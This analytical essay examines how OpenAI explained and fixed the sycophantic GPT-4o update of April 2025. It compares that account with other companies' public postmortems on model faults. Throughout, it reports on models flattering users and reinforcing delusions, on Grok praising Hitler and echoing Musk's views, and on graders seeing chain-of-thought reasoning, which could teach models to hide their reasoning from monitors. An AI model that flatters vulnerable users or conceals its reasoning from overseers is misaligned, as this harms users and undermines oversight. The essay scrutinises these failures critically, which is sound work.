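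GG's sycophancy also complicates the diagnosis. If the click signal was new in the April update, it can't explain flattery in a version from March, so something in the earlier training was already causing it. The strange emails Altman received in March also came before HH, and some may concern a version even older than GG.

After the rollback, GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of people. The Times reports that ChatGPT remained a "yes-man echo chamber" for some of them through the spring and summer, until OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5, in August. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The Times did not sort the cases by version, and some of these people would have been ill whatever the chatbot wrote, so nobody can say how many GG made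 worse. The cases still show that the period after the rollback needed as much scrutiny as the few days before it.

Experts warned at the time that going back a version would not solve the problem. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that fully dealing with sycophancy would take substantial changes in how companies develop and train models. OpenAI could have shown users how much the rollback had reduced sycophancy by testing HH, GG and the version before GG on the same few hundred questions and publishing a score for each.

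### How outsiders judged the disclosure

Willison's comparison with a good outage postmortem fits most of the long post. OpenAI gave a day-by-day timeline, identified the safeguards that had failed, admitted a bad decision and listed what it would change. The comparison is weakest on the cause. Engineers can often reproduce the failure behind an outage and show that their fix prevents it. OpenAI reported no attempt to reproduce the flattery by retraining a model, which would have been slower and more expensive than restarting a server.

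Willison also wished that OpenAI would publish its system prompts, as Anthropic does, so that people would not have to trick the chatbot into revealing them. Lambert would rather have a *Model Spec* than the details of a prompt, because a prompt is whatever wording happened to pass a company's tests, while the *Model Spec* indicates roughly what the tests are for. In this episode, the *Model Spec* let outsiders show that the April model broke OpenAI's own rules, but only the prompts could have helped them check McLaughlin's explanation.

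Lambert expected people to cite the long post as one of the best summaries of how leading companies decide to release a model, and he thought it was a starting point for making the industry more open. A smaller complaint was that OpenAI had given the April model no official name, so he had to call it "GPT-4o-new". Without names and dates for versions, even careful writers disagreed about which model OpenAI had restored.

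John Pressman, a commentator on language models, was much less satisfied. He thought the post was better than nothing but had too little detail to show whether the episode was "a deployment booboo or a five alarm fire". OpenAI might have been careless, or it might have taken every reasonable precaution, which would be bad news about how hard these systems are to control. He considered not knowing which a bigger problem, for the time being, than the behaviour itself, and thought it was one reason people were not taking such warnings seriously enough.

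Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had explained little about how the sycophancy got into the model, but he thought the company had disclosed enough about the launch to justify alarm. On the evidence in the long post, the decision to release the model was indeed careless, but the post gives too little detail about the training for readers to judge that too. Everything OpenAI published is consistent with adding either a modest, carefully filtered click signal, which would have been a reasonable experiment that went wrong, or a large, unfiltered one, which would have been reckless.

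### Why OpenAI may have withheld the rest

Uncertainty is the only documented reason for the gaps. OpenAI described its assessment as early and wrote that it had been "working to fully understand what went wrong". This is a good explanation for the missing ablation and the hedges about memory, but it does not explain the undefined primary signal or the missing weights, test scores and A/B figures, all of which the company must have had before it launched the update.

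Every other reason is an inference, though speed is a likely one. OpenAI published the long post four days after the rollback began, while users and journalists were still asking questions, and a fuller report would have taken longer. A partial account that week served most readers better than a complete one in the autumn would have. But haste doesn't explain why details were still missing at the end of July.

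Whether fear of legal trouble shaped the posts is harder to assess. The Times reports a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, but it came in August, months after both posts, so it cannot have influenced them, though a company's lawyers may anticipate claims. OpenAI also admitted that the launch was the wrong call and that the model's behaviour raised concerns about mental health, which is surprisingly incautious for a company worried about liability. Legal caution would fit better with the absence of names and internal messages, and perhaps with the post being signed only "OpenAI".

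OpenAI might also have worried that people would manipulate the signal. Someone who knows that thumbs-up ratings train the model could organise a campaign to upvote answers that favour a product or a political view. But OpenAI disclosed the fact most useful to such a campaign, which is that the ratings count. Details of its filtering would help an attacker avoid detection, so there is a case for keeping those private. The name of the primary signal and the results of the A/B test would be of little use to an attacker.

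Meta published the weights from its live experiment with heart reactions in the same month as OpenAI's long post, although Lambert counts Meta AI among ChatGPT's major competitors. A company in this market can therefore release such numbers without obvious commercial harm, so trade secrecy may not fully explain why OpenAI withheld them. The comparison is limited because Meta was reporting an experiment with three objectives, while OpenAI would have been revealing part of how it trains its main product.

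Weights also mean little by themselves. A weight of 0.1 on a score that varies widely between answers can matter more than a weight of 0.5 on one that barely varies. Neither a rival nor the public would learn much from OpenAI's weights without the reward models behind them. Disclosing how often the click signal changed which of two answers scored higher would have been more informative, and would have revealed almost nothing about how OpenAI trains its models.

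OpenAI's own earlier reporting is a better test. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published at the model's launch and not in response to a fault, describes two reward signals that OpenAI combined. The main one was a reward model trained on rankings by human trainers. For the second, GPT-4 itself used a written marking scheme to sort answers into categories such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or forbidden content. OpenAI then rewarded the model for refusing requests known to be harmful and for not refusing those known to be safe.

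The two signals sometimes conflicted. OpenAI said it had rewritten some of the conflicting training data for the main reward model and calculated weights for the second signal that would overcome the main model's "undesired preferences". It gave no values for the weights in that passage, but it printed part of a marking scheme and said the training prompts came from sources that included users' conversations.

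In 2023 OpenAI identified its main reward signal, explained how it had built the added one and described how it had settled conflicts between them. In 2025 it disclosed only where the added signal came from. The signal added to GPT-4 was meant to correct the main one, but OpenAI said the signal added in April 2025 helped weaken it. Competition had grown in those two years, and the company may have become more protective of its methods. That could justify keeping the exact weights and filters private, but a plain description of the main signal would have revealed no more than OpenAI did in 2023.

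## What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI tested its next major model, GPT-5, for sycophancy and published the results in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's tests and risks. The report came out with the model on 7 August, three months after the long post. In the section on sycophancy, OpenAI disclosed another new reward signal. The company took conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, scored the models' responses for sycophancy, and used the score in training.

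This signal worked in the opposite direction from the one OpenAI had added in April and resembles the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues later derived. OpenAI did not disclose the signal's weight, who or what assigned the scores, or whether the company still trained on clicks.

According to the card, OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in service after the rollback. Because a prompt has less effect than post-training, the company trained GPT-5 itself to be less sycophantic.

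### The GPT-5 scores

OpenAI's offline evaluation of sycophancy used messages that resembled real traffic and might draw out a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The fast GPT-5 model that answers most questions scored 0.052, which is 64% lower, and the slower reasoning model scored 0.040.

The company also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, using a random sample of responses to real users. It was 69% less common in the fast GPT-5 model than in GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI's A/B tests in April had measured what users liked, but not sycophancy, a fault that users might enjoy.

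These are large improvements, but OpenAI did not explain what a score of 0.145 means, how many messages it used, or how often GPT-4o had been sycophantic in the A/B test. A 69% fall would leave about 3% of responses sycophantic if the original rate was 10%, but more than 12% if it was 40%. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, not the withdrawn April version.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to get a low sycophancy score, then reported a low score in testing. If the same grader produced the scores in training and testing, the model may partly have learned what that grader misses, as Adler had feared. OpenAI does not say in the system card whether it kept a separate grader for testing.

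### From sycophancy to emotional reliance

In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card about sensitive conversations. It introduced tests for two problems that are related to sycophancy but narrower, and later cards kept both tests. The mental health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the emotional reliance test covers responses that encourage an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

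OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published in November, has scores for both but none for sycophancy. The same is true of the safety sections of its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced a harder version of the tests, in which a simulated user adapts to the model over a long conversation and a grader checks every response. OpenAI used this version again in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), its *GPT-5.6* (2026) card for the August update to ChatGPT's default models, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

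| Model and date of card | Sycophancy score | Emotional reliance compared with the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 0.052 (fast), 0.040 (reasoning) | Test still in development |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | None | Slightly worse offline |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | None in the safety sections | Better |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | None | Harder test introduced |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | None in the safety sections | Slightly worse, not statistically significant |
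| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | No section on it | 96.1% of responses acceptable, down from 98.9%; OpenAI called the results comparable |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None in the mental health and alignment sections | Better |

The new tests check whether a chatbot encourages emotional dependence or feeds delusions, so they can't replace the old one. A chatbot could pass both and still call a hopeless business plan genius. The new tests cover some of the worst harm that sycophancy can do, but not the everyday flattery that made the April update notorious.

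OpenAI had a good reason to concentrate on the most serious cases. In the GPT-5 card, it described emotional dependency and distress as important, apparently rare and hard to measure, and said it was consulting clinicians about how to measure them. OpenAI may still run its sycophancy test before each launch without publishing the score, but readers of the later cards cannot tell whether GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI described as more conversational than its predecessor, was also more sycophantic. Willison also found the GPT-5.1 card frustrating because it gave almost no detail about what its tests contained.

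OpenAI could publish a more informative figure, as it did for deception in the GPT-5.2 card. Before releasing GPT-5.2 Thinking, the company used automated monitors to read the reasoning the model wrote while answering users in A/B tests, and reported that the model was deceptive 1.6% of the time. A similar absolute rate for sycophancy would let outsiders compare one model with the next.

### An independent audit

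*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Princeton University, is the most detailed outside comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. It examines how the models treat people who are drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. For half of the study, research assistants with paid accounts pasted messages into the ordinary chat window, because that is how people normally use ChatGPT. For the other half, the team used the API, which lets software send messages to a model and is what researchers normally use for tests.

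Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who would let the chatbot lead them into delusional thinking. It started from 14 opening messages. In one, the user had slept two hours and believed the building's elevators were responding to their thoughts. Across two models and two channels, this made 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

Two research assistants graded every response for four bad behaviours and four good ones, rating each instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). The table gives the average total per response, so a 2 could mean one moderate instance or two mild ones.

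| Behaviour | GPT-4o, chat | GPT-5, chat | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad behaviours | 7.40 | 2.26 | 12.70 | 1.95 |
| Overt praise or sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
| Escalating the drama | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Pushing back | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |

Kirgis and colleagues found 53% less sycophancy with GPT-5 in the chat window, a smaller fall than OpenAI had reported. The two results don't really conflict, because the study had 14 conversations per model, and a rough calculation from its standard errors puts the true fall between about 20% and 70%. They also counted mainly open praise as sycophancy. Treating a user's delusion as true, which is sycophantic in a wider sense, fell by 70%.

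The researchers' results support OpenAI's claim of a real improvement, and human graders whose ratings OpenAI had not used in training found it too. The graders often disagreed about individual responses, with a correlation of only 0.21 between their sycophancy ratings, but the overall difference between the models held whichever grader the researchers used.

GPT-5 improved much less at disagreeing. The small rise in pushback in the chat window could easily be due to chance, and GPT-5 still praised users more than it challenged them. In one conversation, the simulated user claimed to be typing from an ambulance and then from the hospital, and GPT-5 kept responding approvingly.

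GPT-4o behaved far better in the chat window than through the API, referring users to outside help 40 times as often. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5, so some of the responses the researchers credited to GPT-4o may have come from GPT-5. If so, the chat results understate the difference between the two models.

The audit also shows that test results can reverse while a model's name stays the same, which is a problem for anyone trying to check on OpenAI. An earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, tested GPT-5's chat version through the API in mid-August with the same opening messages, and bad behaviours outweighed good ones by about ten to one. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October, good behaviours outweighed bad ones by a similar margin.

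An update probably explains the reversal. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October and later wrote that its work on distress had reduced responses that fell short of its standard by 65 to 80%. The company says this API model follows the version used in ChatGPT, so the reversal suggests that the October version was better than the one before it. GPT-5 had launched in August with a much better sycophancy score than GPT-4o, yet the pre-October version still did far more harm than good in long conversations with a suggestible user. A test of how a model answers fixed messages could easily miss this.

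Other outside tests had similar results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the models in October, they found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it significantly better in simulated crises but still weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile did not make GPT-5.1 significantly more sycophantic, which is also encouraging, though they tested only ten personal conflicts.

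### Whether behaviour now blocks a launch

OpenAI had promised to block a launch over bad model behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Its later system cards describe several launches that went ahead despite a worse result on an offline test of behaviour or safety.

GPT-5.1 Instant launched with slightly worse scores on mental health and emotional reliance than the version it replaced, and GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm. The clearest decline came with GPT-5.6 Sol, which became the default for some paying ChatGPT users in August 2026. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of its responses were unacceptable, compared with 3.3% for the previous model. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference was statistically significant.

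For both GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI answered that it had not seen more undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the model on real users. As in April 2025, a good A/B result seems to have outweighed a warning from another test. But the April A/B test measured users' approval, while the later ones counted bad responses, so a model could not pass just by pleasing people.

Even so, an A/B test is a weak way to rule out a rare harm. Suppose one response in 10,000 is dangerous and each version of the model gives 100,000 responses during the test. The old model would produce about ten dangerous responses and a new model that was 50% worse would produce about 15, a difference that chance could easily cause. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI warned that such measurements had wide error bars because the problem was rare and the tests were small.

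None of this proves that OpenAI broke its promise, which was to treat behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch, not to block one after every decline. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on them than the default model of three months earlier, which scored 85.2%. But OpenAI's cards do not give the score that would stop a release, so outsiders cannot tell what rule OpenAI applied when it decided to launch despite the warning.

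By September 2026 OpenAI had made some behaviour tests a formal requirement. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before OpenAI's own staff could use it widely as a coding agent. The alignment results in the model's card cover deception, among other things, so the requirement fits OpenAI's May 2025 promise to treat deception as a blocking problem.

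It is less clear that the sycophancy episode led to this change. By 2026 OpenAI's models were acting on computers with little supervision, and a deceptive model could do damage that a sycophantic one could not. OpenAI traces its stricter controls on GPT-6 Astra to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which earlier OpenAI models misbehaved during difficult hacking tests. It then strengthened those controls as GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability became clear.

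A formal launch requirement also blocks only models that fail a test. In April 2025 the model had not failed one, but experts disliked its manner while users liked it. OpenAI's hardest promise was to side with the experts in such a case. The release of GPT-6 Astra does not show whether the company would do so, because that model did better than its predecessor on most alignment tests.

### Early testers and release notes

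OpenAI had promised an opt-in "alpha" phase only "in some cases", so a launch without one would not break that promise. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the closest equivalent in OpenAI's system cards, a trial in which nearly 200 early-access partners used the model on real tasks before its release in April 2026. That model was meant for complex work such as coding and research. Partners who want help with spreadsheets are unlikely to notice how a chatbot talks to someone who has just quit their medication, so this kind of trial would be a poor way to catch another update like the one in April 2025.

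OpenAI has done better on its promise to explain updates. The April 2025 update got one paragraph and no name, so Lambert had to make one up. In 2026 OpenAI reported separate safety scores for GPT-5.5 Instant and for its May and June updates, and published a separate card for the August update. But different models can still share a name. After the August update, two models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in service at once, one in ChatGPT and the other in OpenAI's coding and work products. OpenAI distinguishes them in the card by month of release.

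OpenAI also now publishes unflattering results at launch. The GPT-5.3 Instant card reports the declines on self-harm and sexual content, which VentureBeat covered at release along with the model's stilted answers in Korean and Japanese. This largely fulfils the promise to explain known limitations, but the card does not cover flattery.

### Users' signals in training

On 29 April 2025 OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback. The system cards don't explain how OpenAI measures or weights long-term satisfaction. The sycophancy score used to train GPT-5 could serve the same purpose, since it discourages responses that please people now and mislead them later. However, it measures the response, not the user's satisfaction months later.

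The GPT-5 card does disclose one use of users' reactions. ChatGPT had begun using a router, a program that selects either the fast model or the reasoning model to answer. OpenAI wrote that it continuously trains the router on "real signals", including when users switch models, how often they prefer a response, and whether answers are correct.

The first two are short-term signals of the kind that caused trouble in April, but the risk is smaller here because the router only chooses between existing models, so it can't learn to write flattery. It could still learn to send certain questions to whichever model users find more agreeable. In OpenAI's tests, the reasoning model was slightly less sycophantic, so the choice could matter a little.

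The GPT-5 card lists information that users "provide or generate" among the training data, and most of the later cards up to the GPT-5.6 update repeat the sentence. This could include a thumbs-up, a typed complaint or an entire conversation. The corresponding section of the GPT-6 Astra card is shorter and does not mention users as a source. Neither wording shows whether OpenAI kept the click signal of April 2025, with a lower weight or better filtering.

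OpenAI is more open about using complaints for testing. Since GPT-5.5, it has collected conversations in which users flagged a factual error and checked how often a new model makes mistakes on them. For GPT-6 Astra, it also checked whether the model repeated the specific error the user had reported. This is a safer use of feedback than training a model to win approval, because users who complain point the company to a fault it can verify.

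### GPT-4o's return and the Code Orange memo

Many users did not want a less flattering chatbot. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, people complained that it was cold, had forgotten their rapport, and no longer followed the private language they had shared with the old model. Some said OpenAI had killed GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues recount that Altman almost immediately announced that paying users could have GPT-4o back. It was still available to those users when Kirgis and colleagues carried out their audit, but OpenAI has since retired it.

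OpenAI thus gave its paying customers continued access to a model that had scored nearly three times as sycophantic as the replacement in its own tests. There was a case for doing so, because people had come to depend on GPT-4o and losing it overnight could also hurt them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. But the people most attached to the old model probably included some of those it could harm most.

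In October Altman announced a coming version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o, and said it would act like a friend only if the user wanted that. He argued that OpenAI could relax its restrictions because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Users could soon pick a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Offering a choice of tone need not bring back sycophancy, since a friend can be warm and still point out a mistake. A sycophancy score for each personality would be needed to tell whether the friendly setting does.

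The company was also worried about growth. That same month Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who could see the message on Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by year's end.

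OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, its spokeswoman, told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals". A target for daily users is compatible with that aim, because a more useful chatbot would also attract more people, but a count of daily users doesn't show why they come back. Even if the target was never used in training, managers who needed 5% more daily users would have had a reason to prefer the candidate model that brought people back most often, which is how OpenAI had chosen HH.

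## When AI companies explain a model's faults in public

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's long post, Elon Musk's company xAI had to explain a fault in its own chatbot. xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI published more explanations during 2025 and 2026. Several are more detailed than anything OpenAI published about sycophancy, but much of the detail concerns system prompts or serving software, which runs a finished model for its users. Such faults can ruin a chatbot's answers even when nothing has gone wrong in training, so a thorough account of one reveals almost nothing about reward signals.

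### Faults in prompts and serving software

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on X asked it about baseball, video games or a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about white farmers. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response, because Grok kept making nearly identical points. Almost two days after the change to Grok, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025). The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop staff from changing them without review.

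On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update on the night of 7 July had restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations on the instructions and published the three lines it held responsible, including one that told Grok to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI found that the lines had led Grok to put engaging the user above its own values and to reinforce any leanings the user had already shown. A few lines of text were enough to bring out a fault close to the one OpenAI had in April.

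xAI had better evidence about the cause than OpenAI did, and it was much easier to get, since xAI did not have to retrain anything. But xAI went further and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Prompt ablations can show that Grok needed those lines to misbehave, but they can't show that any other model would have praised Hitler when given the same lines. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that the output didn't surprise him, because developers first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet.

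A week later xAI explained two more oddities, this time in its new model, Grok 4. One was that when users asked what it thought about a topic, the model searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order "to align itself with the company" (xAI's statement, quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI changed the prompt and published the change, but this does not explain why training would produce such a habit.

Anthropic's explanations are more technical. In August 2025 users began to complain that its Claude models had got worse, and on 17 September the company published *A postmortem of three recent issues*. One bug sent requests to servers meant for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The hardest bug to find was in a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular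 chip, and it could exclude the model's most probable next word. Anthropic printed some of the code involved and gave a test case to the engineers who had developed the faulty algorithm. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers with the thumbs-down button.

In April 2026 Anthropic explained a second round of complaints, about its programming tool Claude Code, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt limiting most final responses to 100 words. Weeks of testing had found no harm from that line, but when Anthropic later removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed that the line lowered performance by 3%.

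The Claude Code post mentions training only once, in a list of tools for making models less wordy, all of which Anthropic says it used. The public therefore knows the exact word limit in the prompt, but not whether Anthropic had also rewarded brevity in training, or how strongly.

### Faults in reward design

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the fullest public account of a faulty reward signal, explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. It rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that the word was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

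OpenAI compared the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. OpenAI had applied this signal only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate without the prompt. This may be partly because OpenAI reuses its models' answers as examples for later fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in its fine-tuning data, and staff noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model.

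At the time of the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI wrote that it fine-tunes models partly on responses from existing ones. Flattery could spread from model to model in the same way as the goblins. If it did, withdrawing an update, or even deleting a reward signal, would not be enough to remove it. OpenAI has not reported checking for this.

The goblin post is a clear improvement on the sycophancy post. In it, OpenAI identified the reward signal, explained its purpose, described how it had traced the fault, and said it had removed the signal. OpenAI did not disclose the signal's weight, how the signal produced its scores, or how much higher answers that mentioned creatures scored. It also did not report retraining a model without the signal to confirm the diagnosis.

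Two other disclosures concern an error that ordinary users could not have noticed. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or CoT, before they answer. Researchers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the system that scores answers also receives the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and omit anything that would lower the score. Companies that want to rely on the reasoning therefore try to keep it from affecting the score.

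In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, or attempts at a training task. The affected tasks involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it had plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In a footnote to the passage, the company said it had redacted some content to protect its intellectual property.

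*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes two earlier errors of this kind. One affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6. The other, with Opus 4, seems to have come from confusion about whether Anthropic wanted to avoid training against the chain of thought at all. Redwood estimated that someone who inspected 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the larger error, which affected 8% of samples. The chance of missing an error that common in 100 samples is about one in 4,000. The same inspection would almost certainly have missed the Opus 4.6 error.

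Redwood praised OpenAI in the same article for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had built a system to detect the error, scanned its past training runs, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts. Until the disclosure, specialists who follow the subject closely had believed that OpenAI had avoided the mistake.

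OpenAI also showed Redwood a draft of its post and added answers to the group's most important questions. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed that the error probably did little damage. Part of the evidence was a kind of experiment missing from the sycophancy posts. OpenAI reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no change in how well the model's reasoning could be monitored. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

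The reviewer still worried that the grader could have taught a model to stop admitting to a dangerous aim. If the model had admitted to one in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader had marked it down each time, that would be 15 attempts in every million, too few to move OpenAI's overall measures. Whether that would be enough to change the model's behavior depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive.

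### The explanations side by side

| Explanation | Training cause named | Reward or data described | Numbers given | Checked by outsiders | Further disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sycophancy, May 2025 | Yes, tentatively | Source of one added signal | None on training | No | A sycophancy score in GPT-5's training, but no firmer diagnosis |
| xAI, South Africa, May 2025 | No, a changed prompt | No | Time of the change | Golbeck's own test suggested a hard-coded answer | System prompts published |
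| xAI, "MechaHitler", July 2025 | No, xAI ruled the model out | No | 16 hours live | No check of its ablations reported | New prompt, and two faults in Grok 4 |
| Anthropic, serving bugs, September 2025 | No | No | Many | Compiler's engineers received a test case | A separate post on new faults in 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude Code, April 2026 | No | Passing mention of training for brevity | Dates, and one test result | None reported | A new channel for explaining product decisions |
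| OpenAI, goblins, April 2026 | Yes | Purpose of the signal, and how the habit spread | Several, but no weight | Users can switch off the instruction that suppresses goblins | None known |
| Anthropic, scored reasoning, April 2026 | Yes | Which kinds of task exposed the reasoning | 8% of episodes | Redwood commented from published material | Followed disclosures about two earlier models |
| OpenAI, scored reasoning, 2026 | Yes | That graders saw the reasoning | 1.5% of attempts for one model | Redwood reviewed a draft | Answers added after the review |

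Both companies that explained a reward fault gave figures for how far it had spread, but neither disclosed how much weight any reward signal carried. Outside checking was weak throughout. The strongest check was Redwood's review of OpenAI's draft, and even there the reviewer had to take several statements on trust.

### When companies choose to explain

A company seems most likely to explain a fault that users can see, that embarrasses the company, that it can quickly reverse, and that it loses little by explaining. The April sycophancy meets all four conditions, at least for the partial explanation OpenAI gave, and so do both Grok incidents. xAI had removed the offending instructions before it explained them, and it was already publishing Grok's prompts.

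Anthropic's serving faults also fit this pattern, although they took weeks to fix. Willison wrote of the September postmortem that Anthropic's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit", which gave the company a strong reason to show that it understood the problem. The people complaining about Claude Code were paying customers, and Anthropic reset their usage limits on the day it published its explanation.

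The goblin case fits less well. OpenAI first measured the goblin mentions in November and still had not removed them from GPT-5.5 in April, when it was suppressing them with an instruction. That instruction also made the fault embarrassing. Roth recounts in The Verge that OpenAI published its explanation after Wired reported that the company had told its coding model never to talk about goblins. By then OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality and the reward behind it, so it was disclosing the design of something it no longer used. OpenAI may still use the primary reward signal of 2025 in some form, which could be one reason the company has never described it.

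Visibility and quick reversal can't explain the disclosures about scored reasoning, because users had not complained and the companies could not undo the training of models they had already released. Most of the embarrassment came from the disclosure itself, as the title of Redwood's article shows. Anthropic had another reason to disclose the flaw. It was publishing a report on how dangerous its model might be, and leaving out a known flaw in training would have misled the specialists who were meant to read it. OpenAI may have found it easier to admit the error after Anthropic had done so.

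Finding out what makes a company likely to explain a model's faults requires comparing cases where it explained them with cases where it stayed silent. One silent case is GG, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled back to. Altman had publicly complained about the last couple of updates, so the fault was visible and embarrassing. But OpenAI had no better model ready to replace GG, and it never explained why GG flattered people.

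The goblin post also leaves a fault unexplained. OpenAI began looking into verbal tics because users had complained that GPT-5.1 was "oddly overfamiliar" in conversation. The company explained the goblins in detail but did not return to the overfamiliarity, which is much closer to sycophancy and much harder to count. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum essay, adds a more doubtful example, the garbled reasoning of OpenAI's model o3, which it says was never explained. Some of that reasoning contained remarks such as "I'm going insane." Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is withholding the cause or doesn't know it.

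The cases suggest that companies often explain a fault because it is visible and embarrassing, and that they do so more readily when they have a remedy to announce. The drawbacks of disclosure have more effect on how much they explain than on whether they explain at all. xAI could publish a whole prompt, while OpenAI did not disclose the scale of its training and Anthropic redacted part of its report.

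### Why these explanations are worth having

Explanations of this kind are more specific than general statements about training. Before the goblin post, researchers could only suspect that a reward meant for one personality might change a model's manner everywhere. The post documented a case in a product that hundreds of millions of people use and described how the company found it. OpenAI also published a command that removes the anti-goblin instruction from its coding tool, so anyone can compare the model's answers with and without the instruction.

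Companies also have a motive to explain faults publicly. If users notice a fault and the company says nothing, they will come up with their own explanation, often one worse than the truth. Some of Claude's users suspected Anthropic of quietly serving them a weaker model to save money, and the company opened its postmortem by denying that it ever reduces quality because of demand. A detailed account of the real bugs was the best way to make that denial believable.

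Software engineers already know how to write such accounts. After an outage, many teams write a blameless report, which looks for weaknesses in the process rather than singling out a person, so that those involved can say what happened without fear. Anthropic followed this custom closely in September 2025. In a status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), it logged the complaints as an incident, promised a postmortem for the following week, and linked to it five days later.

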